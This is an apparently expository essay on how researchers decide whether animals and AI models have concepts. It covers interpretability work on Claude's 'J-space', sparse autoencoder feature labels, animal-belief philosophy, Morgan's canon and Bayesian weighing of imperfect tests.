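Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace, a theory on which the brain's specialised processes share selected information by broadcasting it widely. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they conclude that the J-space makes information globally available, as their theory requires, and shows early signs of self-monitoring. They also note that Claude lacks the brain's self-sustaining loops of activity, a body and a lasting memory of events. The J-space holds an estimated 25 active items, more than the three or four usually attributed to human working memory, but many overlap, so the 25 may amount to about six ideas.

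In one follow-up experiment, a passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when told to name a different country. This is good evidence that the representation does more than produce the word "France".

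Patrick Butlin and three colleagues wrote one of the three assessments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published. They accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these form a single system. The lens selects vectors that strongly affect later words, so wide influence may be all they have in common. The token vocabulary is also a poor list of concepts, since it can contain separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" but none for "sheepdog".

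In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads research on how language models work at Google DeepMind, describes his team's attempt to repeat the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. The team found a weak effect on reports and reproduced the results across languages, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unstated step. Those trials therefore don't show that Qwen reasoned through the step, since the vectors for France and Paris may simply be related. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy and still finds the evidence from Claude persuasive. His team also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" after ambiguous sentences. A lens limited to English words might not have produced such a clear result.

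### Having a concept and reporting it

Concept injection mostly tests whether a model can report having a concept such as TREE, not whether it has the concept. The researcher makes the TREE vector from the model's own activations, so the model must already respond differently to text about trees. If it fails to report the injection, it may still group trees together and reason about them. Naming the injected concept shows that the model can match a state to a word, but not that it could conclude anything about an unfamiliar tree.

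In the J-space experiment, Claude went on writing Spanish after the swap, so it was using information about the language that the altered state didn't control. Similarly, some people in Hull's experiment could name new characters but couldn't say what the characters had in common. Yet when Claude had to draw a conclusion from the language, it relied on the altered state, which it can report. If having a concept requires using a grouping in further thought, Claude may be able to put many of its concepts into words. A concept without a single-token name could be an exception, and the basic lens would probably miss it.

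An invented category would help researchers test separately whether a model can use a concept and whether it can report it. They could train the model on examples of a category that has no name, then check whether it draws correct conclusions about new members. They could also ask it to describe the category, and ask a second model to describe it after seeing only the first model's answers. If the first model reasoned well, but its description predicted which new items it would accept no better than the second model's description did, it would have shown that it could use the concept without showing any special ability to report it.

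## Describing a non-human concept in human words

Even good evidence that an animal or a network groups things together may not reveal what the grouping is based on. When a pigeon sorts photographs of trees, "tree" is the experimenter's word, and the bird may be sorting by leafiness or by a mixture of properties with no English name. The pigeons trained on displays of icons seemed to have learned SAME and DIFFERENT, until smaller displays showed that they were responding to variety. English has a word for what those pigeons learned, but it may not have one for every animal's groupings.

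### The dog at the oak

In *Racionalne životinje* (a translation of his essay "Rational Animals"), Davidson discusses a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought we could rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and nothing seems to settle whether the dog thinks of it that way. Even the word "tree" may attribute too much to the dog, because on his view, to think of something as a tree, the dog would also need general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn.

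In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) describes Fido, a dog who watches his master bury a bone and then digs at the spot. Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and a plastic bone with the right flavouring would fool him. We wouldn't say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones, so Stich thinks it is wrong to say that Fido does.

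The philosopher David Armstrong had replied that we can talk about the dog's belief without knowing its exact content. On his view, "Fido believes there is a bone in the yard" means that Fido has some concept of his own that applies to more or less the same things as our word "bone", and animal psychologists may one day find out what it is. Stich supposes that they succeed, and have a complete list of the shapes, textures and surface chemicals that make Fido treat something as a bone. They still can't state his belief, because "there is a bone in front of me" implies knowledge of bones that he lacks, and "there is an object with these chemicals in front of me" implies knowledge of chemistry.

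According to Stich, we can put a creature's belief into words only if its other beliefs are largely like ours. He thinks a dog has states that combine with its desires to cause behaviour, as beliefs do, but that we can't say what they are beliefs about. Our ordinary idea of belief, in his view, doesn't settle whether such states count as beliefs, and he concludes that animals partly do and partly don't have them.

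### Treating the description as approximate

One response is that there is no definite content to describe. Davidson went further and denied that the dog has beliefs at all, but his argument that belief requires language is weak. His requirement of background beliefs is also too strict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports an objection by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore that no two people share all their background beliefs about anything, so by Davidson's standard no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. If a partial match is enough between people, we need a reason why it could never be enough between a person and a dog.

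Starzak and Newen argue in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that we can have good reason to think an animal has beliefs before we can say what they are. A belief can contribute to many different actions, depending on what else the animal believes and wants. They contrast this flexibility with the behavior of the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. Plovers can learn which people are harmless, but once they have identified a predator near the nest, they always respond in the same way, so Starzak and Newen would not count this as a belief about predators. They also argue that descriptions of an animal's beliefs can be accurate enough to explain what it does.

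Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, accepts approximate descriptions but thinks they can never become exact. We translate a foreign sentence by matching its words with ours, but he argues that animal thoughts have no parts that match our words. He compares the task to translating the Mona Lisa into words. "A woman smirking slyly" is true but fits countless other pictures. A list of the colour at every point would let someone reproduce the painting, but it would describe coloured points, not a woman. Similarly, a list of the chemicals that set a dog digging would describe chemicals, not what the dog is thinking.

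Beck's conclusion is plausible, but it matters less for research than it seems to. The list of chemicals doesn't express Fido's thought, but we could use it to predict what he digs up, including the plastic bone. We can also test a rough description. Suppose we say that Malcolm's dog thinks the cat is up "a tall thing that cats climb". If so, the dog should also bark up a lamppost that it has seen cats climb, and should pay less attention to a tree that cats can't climb. We can test some of Davidson's alternatives too. If the dog thinks of the oak as the tree the cat climbed last time, it should run there even when it has lost sight of the cat. Experiments can rule out some English descriptions of the dog's thought, but they won't narrow the choice to one.

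### A minimal concept of death

Monsó (2019) shows how to build such a description in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*. She starts with seven things that developmental psychologists look for when studying how children understand death. For each, she asks whether someone could lack it and still understand death.

| Part of the scientific concept | Needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The dead no longer function | Yes | Someone who thought that all functions continued would be confused about what death is |
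| Death is irreversible | Yes | Otherwise death would be like sleep |
| All living things die | No | If some people turned out to be immortal, "Smith died" would mean the same as before |
| I will die | No | As above |
| Death is inevitable | No | As above |
| Death has bodily causes | No | People can have a concept of arthritis without knowing its cause |
| The time of death is unpredictable | No | An execution has a predictable time |

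On Monsó's definition, an animal has a minimal concept of death if it can classify some dead individuals as dead with some reliability, where being dead means that they:

- would be expected to do the things that living beings typically do,
- don't do them, and
- can't do them again.

She leaves these things out because they depend on what the animal knows about the living. An animal with no idea of digestion can't notice that digestion has stopped. A playful animal might mainly notice that the dead don't play.

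This partly answers Stich, who assumed that using our word for an animal's concept commits us to most of what we believe about the subject. Monsó makes a much smaller commitment and states it, so a reader who learns that an ape has a "minimal concept of death" knows not to credit it with any idea of its own mortality. She still has to choose which parts of the concept are essential. Her defense of that choice is about our word rather than about apes, since she argues that a concept without those parts would be too alien to call a concept of death.

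The definition also shows what to look for. Rats bury their dead, but they will also bury an anaesthetised rat or a piece of wood if someone has sprinkled it with a chemical that decaying rats give off. Like the ants that carry off live nestmates, they seem to be responding to a smell. Monsó lists nine kinds of behaviour that would be better evidence, especially if many of them occurred consistently in one species. They include the following:

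| Part of the concept | Behaviour that would support it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting signs of life | Nudging, hitting or threatening a body, perhaps to get a response | The animal takes the body to be alive |
| Noticing their absence | Carrying a dead infant by the mouth, or letting its head go under water | Carelessness, or a response to limpness or smell |
| Expecting no recovery | Abandoning the body, and doing so sooner after earlier experience of death | Hormonal changes or decay |

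Experiments with real deaths raise ethical problems. One proposal was to play monkeys the calls of their recently dead infants, which Monsó considers cruel. She suggests testing the abilities that a concept of death requires with a machine that gives food until it breaks in a way that is visibly permanent. An animal that understands this should stop trying and look for food elsewhere. She accepts that passing would show only that the animal can grasp loss of function and irreversibility, because the machine was never alive.

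An animal may give up on a machine just because it has stopped dispensing food, so the test needs one more control. Researchers could compare a smashed machine with one that is switched off but looks intact. An animal that abandons the smashed machine at first sight but keeps returning to the intact one can't be relying only on the lack of food.

### Labels for features in a network

Stich's imaginary psychologists needed years to find out what Fido responds to. Researchers can collect this kind of evidence about a network much faster, because they can run the network on as many texts as they like. To label a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, they usually record how active it is across a large body of text and pick out the passages where it is most active. A person or a language model then writes a short description of what these passages have in common.

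The texts that activate a feature most strongly are a biased sample. They don't show what happens when the feature is only weakly active, or which similar texts don't activate it. Researchers therefore need to test the label on new texts and count both those that fit the label but don't activate the feature (missed cases) and those that activate the feature but don't fit the label (false alarms).

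Suppose the strongest examples for a feature all mention the Forth Bridge in Scotland, and a language model labels the feature "bridge". Researchers then collect 100 new texts about the Forth Bridge and 100 about other bridges. The feature is active on 90 of the first group and 5 of the second. The label "bridge" is therefore wrong for 105 of the 200 texts, because the feature is inactive on them. The label "Forth Bridge" is wrong for only 15, which are the 10 Forth Bridge texts where the feature is inactive and the 5 other texts where it is active. The narrower label is clearly better, although both labels fit all the strongest examples.

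Even the better label could mislead someone using it to interpret a single activation. If ordinary text mentions other bridges 50 times as often as the Forth Bridge, the feature will be active on 90 of every 100 texts about the Forth Bridge and 250 of the corresponding 5,000 about other bridges. Only 26 percent of its activations (90/340) will then come from texts about the Forth Bridge. Counting only strong activations might remove most of the false alarms. The researchers would also need texts about Scottish landmarks and red steel structures, because the 200 texts about bridges can't show whether the feature responds to those.

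In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Only a little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Jing Huang and colleagues then took some of the most highly rated labels and tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its label and no others. Even these labels had high error rates. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so labels for sparse features may do better, but those labels need the same test.

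Some features have no subject matter to name. Hoang and colleagues point to one active on every token that follows a punctuation mark. They also looked for features that help a model repeat a sequence of random words, such as "attorney impair georgia". Labeling such a feature by the topics of its strongest examples would be wrong, because the examples share a task rather than a subject.

### Divided categories and categories with gaps

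Labels also depend on how many features a researcher tells the autoencoder to find. When Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature was for San Francisco. A dictionary of 4 million features had two in its place, and a dictionary of 34 million had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. The dictionaries describe the same model in different levels of detail, so the number of features is a poor guide to the number of concepts the model has.

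The type of autoencoder also matters. Hoang and colleagues searched automatically for the features needed to change which country Gemma-2-2B places a city in. The search selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 features from three dictionaries of about 65,000 each. The model was the same each time, so "the feature for a city's country" has no clear meaning here.

A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in a category. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues studied features that seemed to track the first letter of a word. A feature for words that begin with S might be active on almost all of them but inactive on "short", because a separate feature for "short" encoded its first letter instead.

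The penalty on total feature strength favours a single feature that covers both the word "short" and its first letter over two separate ones, so the feature for S can stay inactive on that word.

The model may well group "short" with other words that begin with S even if the feature for S doesn't fire on it, because the information is still in the activation. Researchers can check this with a probe trained on words with known first letters. A gap in a feature is therefore weaker evidence about the model's categories than a gap in its behaviour, such as failing to include "short" in a list of words that begin with S.

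Features can also change when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same data from one Llama model, and found that the runs shared only about 30 percent of their features. That year, Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported much better agreement with a suitable design, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. A feature that appears in every run is less likely to be an accident of the starting point. But absorption could also recur in every run, because every run uses the penalty that causes it.

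### Concepts taught through chess positions

All these labels use existing words, which may not fit what a system has learned. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have, and to teach those ideas without naming them.

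"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for concepts in AlphaZero as directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it considered and rejected. The paper kept only the directions that another version of the program could learn from example positions and that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied similar positions with AlphaZero's moves shown, and finally tried new positions.

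All four players did better at the end, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The results are promising, but each player saw only a few positions at each stage, and the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. Practice or a greater willingness to consider strange-looking moves could also have helped. Comparing the players with others who had studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would help separate these effects from learning a particular concept.

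If the improvement comes from the examples, the positions have something in common that people can learn and apply to new ones. This is a transfer test in which the human is the learner. The grandmasters might still have learned a narrower rule that worked on the test positions instead of AlphaZero's concept, just as pigeons can sort photographs by a cue the experimenter didn't intend. To check, researchers could choose positions in which the narrower rule and AlphaZero's direction favour different moves. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program.

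### New words for a model's distinctions

Another approach is to give people and models a new word. The Jacobian lens can name a state only with a single item from the model's vocabulary, but researchers can add to that vocabulary. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed training a new word from examples of what it should mean, adjusting only the vector for that word. A user can then put the word in a request, for instance to ask for an answer of a certain length or one that the model would rate highly.

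Because the model's other weights don't change, the word can only use abilities the model already has. But it may be just a convenient control, like a steering vector that people can type. A word trained on answers the model rates highly might combine accuracy, politeness and length, with no single concept that unites them.

In a follow-up study, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in ordinary language. They tested each explanation by replacing the word with it in a prompt and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations included what the researchers called machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model's answers in a similar way. In these cases, the explanation predicted the model's behaviour but didn't help people understand the concept.

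A stricter test would include people, who would see answers that the model had written with and without the new word and then sort new answers into the same two groups. Some of the new answers should be long but accurate, and others short but wrong, so that people couldn't succeed by judging length alone. If their sorting matched the model's, they would have learned to use the word, even if they could define it no better than Hull's participants could define the characters they had learned to name.

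## Reaching a verdict from several imperfect tests

An animal or machine can pass most tests for a concept without having the concept. A pigeon can sort new photographs of trees by their resemblance to ones it remembers, and a chatbot can define a tree by repeating what people have written. Researchers therefore have to judge how strongly the results of several tests together support the claim that the animal or machine has the concept.

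### How much a pass is worth

A pass counts in favour of a concept in proportion to how much likelier it is with the concept than under the best rival explanation. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, expresses this in odds (the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | concept) / P(pass | rival)

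Statisticians call the fraction at the end the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a monkey has the concept TREE, and that a monkey without it would rely on green leaves instead. The first test uses summer photographs, and 90 percent of monkeys with the concept would pass it, but so would 60 percent of monkeys without it. The second test adds bare winter trees and leafy bushes. On this test, 90 percent of monkeys with the concept would still pass, but only 10 percent of those without it would.

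| Result | Odds | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.25 | 20% |
| Pass on the first test only | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
| Pass on the second test only | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Pass on both, if they are independent | 0.25 × 1.5 × 9 = 3.375 | 77% |
| Pass on the first, fail on the second | 0.375 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.042 | 4% |

Researchers rarely know the real percentages, but they can estimate how often a rival explanation would produce a pass by building a system that works that way and testing it. The simulated bee brain that solved a matching task gave such an estimate for one rival, and an untrained network gives one for a probe. Scores need to be compared with what each plausible rival would produce, as well as with guessing. The crows that matched pairs of shapes would almost never have scored so well by guessing, but they might have done so by comparing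 how varied the pairs were. The likelihood ratio against that rival is close to 1, so the scores hardly change the odds that the crows used a concept rather than compared variety.

Failing a test is strong evidence that a thinker lacks a concept only if thinkers with the concept would usually pass. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of dogs and object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden things. In one task, an experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and early researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Later work found that the container distracted them, and several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. If 30 percent of dogs with the ability and 20 percent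 of those without it would pass such a task, a failure would lower the probability that a dog has the ability only from 20 to 18 percent.

Language models face similar obstacles. They may process a common number such as 100 as a single token, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward for them. Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem.

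### Tests that share a shortcut

The researcher can multiply likelihood ratios only if the tests are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make passing the other more likely, both among monkeys with the concept and among monkeys without it. Suppose the researcher repeats the first test with new summer photographs. A monkey that passed by looking for green leaves will pass again, so 60 percent of monkeys without the concept will pass both tests, not the 36 percent that multiplication would give. If the monkeys with the concept also perform consistently, the likelihood ratio for the two passes together is still 1.5, and the probability that the monkey has the concept stays at 27 percent. If the researcher wrongly treated ten such passes as independent, the calculated probability would rise to 94 percent.

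A control condition can be open to the same shortcut as the main test. In *Simple Minds*, Heyes discusses an experiment in which six chimpanzees chose between tokens of two colours. One colour earned a slice of banana each for the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure, while the other fed only the chooser. The chimpanzees preferred the first colour when a partner was present and chose at random when nobody was there. The experimenters took this as evidence that the chimpanzees were sensitive to a partner's needs.

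The banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Heyes suggests that the chimpanzees had come to like the sound because it preceded food, and that feeding two animals produced twice as much rustling. This would explain both the preference and its disappearance when there was no partner to unwrap anything, so the control is not evidence against her explanation. She proposes playing the sound from the partner's enclosure while the chooser can see that the partner has received no food. The preference should persist if the chooser likes the rustling and disappear if it cares about feeding its partner.

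Tests on a network's activations can share a flaw in the same way. If a researcher finds a TREE direction using only sentences about gardens, the direction may represent gardening instead. A probe, a steering experiment and a concept injection that use this direction would all have the same flaw. A test of the model's conclusions about trees in a desert or a shipyard would be more independent.

### Morgan's canon and the starting odds

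The starting figure of 20 percent also needs justification. In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should never explain an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one can explain it. His dog opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head, a movement it had first made by accident and then learned to repeat. Someone who saw only the finished skill could have thought the dog understood latches.

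The rule, known as Morgan's canon, is still popular. Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) surveyed 210 researchers for *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, and over 70 percent endorsed the canon, many with reservations. Only about a fifth of the people they contacted replied, so the figure may not represent the whole field.

People who accept the canon don't all mean the same thing by it. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes four versions:

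| Version | Advice when a lower and a higher process would both explain the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Never explain animal behaviour by mental states |
| Conservative | Accept the lower explanation |
| Restraining | Don't accept the higher explanation, but don't assume the lower one either |
| Cautionary | Remember cases such as Clever Hans; there is no specific rule |

Defenders of the canon give several reasons for it. Karin-D'Arcy argues that it leads psychologists to design better experiments. Shettleworth points out that simple kinds of learning are known to be widespread, which makes them more likely explanations than rare abilities. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reconstruct Morgan's own reasoning from two assumptions, that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one and that a new faculty evolves only if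 it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour gives no reason to think that the higher one evolved. They mainly aim to explain the argument and don't claim to have vindicated the canon.

Critics object that the canon makes researchers less likely to credit an animal with an ability it lacks, but more likely to deny one it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar bias in standard statistics, where researchers often take the absence of an ability as the null hypothesis and treat false positives as worse than false negatives. Fitzpatrick adds that for much of the twentieth century psychologists accepted explanations based on conditioning without enough evidence. He also doubts that Karl von Frisch would have discovered the honeybees' dance language if he had settled for the simplest explanation available when he began,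 that bees follow the scent of returning foragers.

Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism, under which researchers should endorse an explanation, higher or lower, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. This fits the arithmetic better than the Conservative version does. When two explanations predict a result equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, but under the Conservative version researchers would choose the lower explanation.

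Shettleworth's argument can still justify different starting probabilities for different species. An ability to monitor one's own thinking is less probable in a fruit fly than in a chimpanzee. Researchers should state their starting probability and show how much their conclusion depends on it. The two passes that raised a starting probability of 20 percent to 77 would raise 50 percent to 93, but 5 percent only to 42. Researchers should also keep the probability separate from the harm that each kind of error would do. Someone who designs enclosures might have good reason to act on a 30 percent chance that monkeys have a certain ability, but that reason doesn't make the ability more likely.

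### What counts as simpler

Many psychologists now read Morgan's canon as a preference for simpler explanations, although Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true. He thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was often the one we would give for a person's.

Different kinds of simplicity can favour different explanations of an animal's behaviour. Associative learning, in which an animal links events that occur together, is well established in every major group of vertebrates and in bees, snails and flatworms, so explanations based on it don't have to assume a new ability. But they may have to assume that the animal remembers a great deal, or that its past rewards happened to teach it the right behaviour. Counting evolutionary changes can also favour the more sophisticated explanation. If chimpanzees and people solve a problem in similar ways, one ability inherited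 from a common ancestor requires fewer changes than two that arose separately. Heyes concludes that researchers should always consider associative learning but never accept it by default.

A large network has no ancestors of this kind to guide the choice. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) proposes a basic stimulus-response mechanism as the default instead. It argues that engineers know exactly how they built language models and that such a mechanism is enough to explain the fluent text, so only extraordinary evidence could establish deeper processes. This comes close to the redescription fallacy, because knowing how engineers built and trained a network doesn't reveal what its weights compute.

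Memorisation is also a more plausible rival explanation for a network than for an animal. Remembering 800 pictures is impressive for a pigeon, but 800 short sentences would take up a tiny part of a large model's capacity. A general method, like the one the small network used to add and take remainders, needs less storage than a complete table of answers but more steps to produce each answer, so which explanation is simpler depends on whether one counts storage or steps. A more useful question is which rival methods the network could have learned from its training data, and how often each would pass the test.

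### How far the verdict reaches

Even if we were nearly certain that a system has a concept, we would still not know how much it can do with it. In a September 2026 preprint (a paper released before peer review), Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method of searching it. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. They then receive reports about a different network of paths between six places, covering all 15 possible connections. One system uses the reports to make a new map, while the other keeps using the old one.

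A researcher can reveal this difference only by giving the systems a new place to map. Both systems give the same answers to questions about the old map, so each of those questions has a likelihood ratio of 1, and asking a thousand of them leaves the odds unchanged.

Learning a rule from a description is also different from working it out from examples. In another of Wu's cases, devices may have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and one of six possible rules determines which devices belong to a category. A system might apply any rule it is given in words, such as "a charge and either a trigger or a gate", but be unable to find the rule from labelled devices, even though six well-chosen devices would be enough to identify it.

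The table adapts Wu's five achievements to concepts.

| Achievement | What would show it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Recognising the same thing in pictures, names and descriptions | Whether the system could learn to track something new |
| Applying | Correct conclusions about new members of a category | Whether it could have found the category itself |
| Learning from a description | Using a new category after reading its definition | Whether it could learn the category from examples |
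| Learning from examples | Using a new category after seeing labelled members | Whether it could choose useful examples to ask about |
| Retaining | Using the category again after an interruption | Whether it would last longer or survive without the same support |

These achievements don't build on each other in a fixed order. Someone can remember a map for years without being able to make one, and a chatbot might learn a category from examples and lose it when the conversation ends. A verdict should also specify which system succeeded. If a language model solves a puzzle with the help of a program that generates and checks candidate rules, the success belongs to the combination and may be weak evidence of what the model can do alone.

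Wu's systems are imaginary, so they don't show that any real model can't make a new map. Learning a concept from a description also doesn't make it inferior, since people learn many of their concepts that way.

### A model verdict

For the two crows that matched pairs of shapes, a verdict might read:

Here, a crow has the concept SAME if it groups pairs by whether their two items match, whatever the items are, and uses this grouping to choose between new pairs. Two hooded crows chose the pair with the right relation on 61 to 77 percent of trials for each property tested (size, shape and colour), although either choice earned food. They may have compared how varied the pairs were, which would lead to the same choices. The evidence supports the claim that these two birds can apply some grouping to new pairs that differ in these properties, but does not settle whether the grouping is SAME. It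 also does not establish how they learned the grouping, how long they would remember it or whether other crows could do the same. The birds would be unlikely to have SAME if they treated a large display with one odd shape as matching a pair of identical items.

For that last test, a researcher could show the crows sixteen shapes, fifteen of them identical, and let them choose between an identical pair and a non-identical one. The display has an entropy of 0.34 bits, which is closer to the identical pair's 0 than to the other pair's 1, so a crow that compares variety should choose the identical pair. A crow that applies SAME strictly should choose the other. The researcher would first need to check that the birds could spot the odd shape, since a crow that overlooked it would also choose the identical pair.
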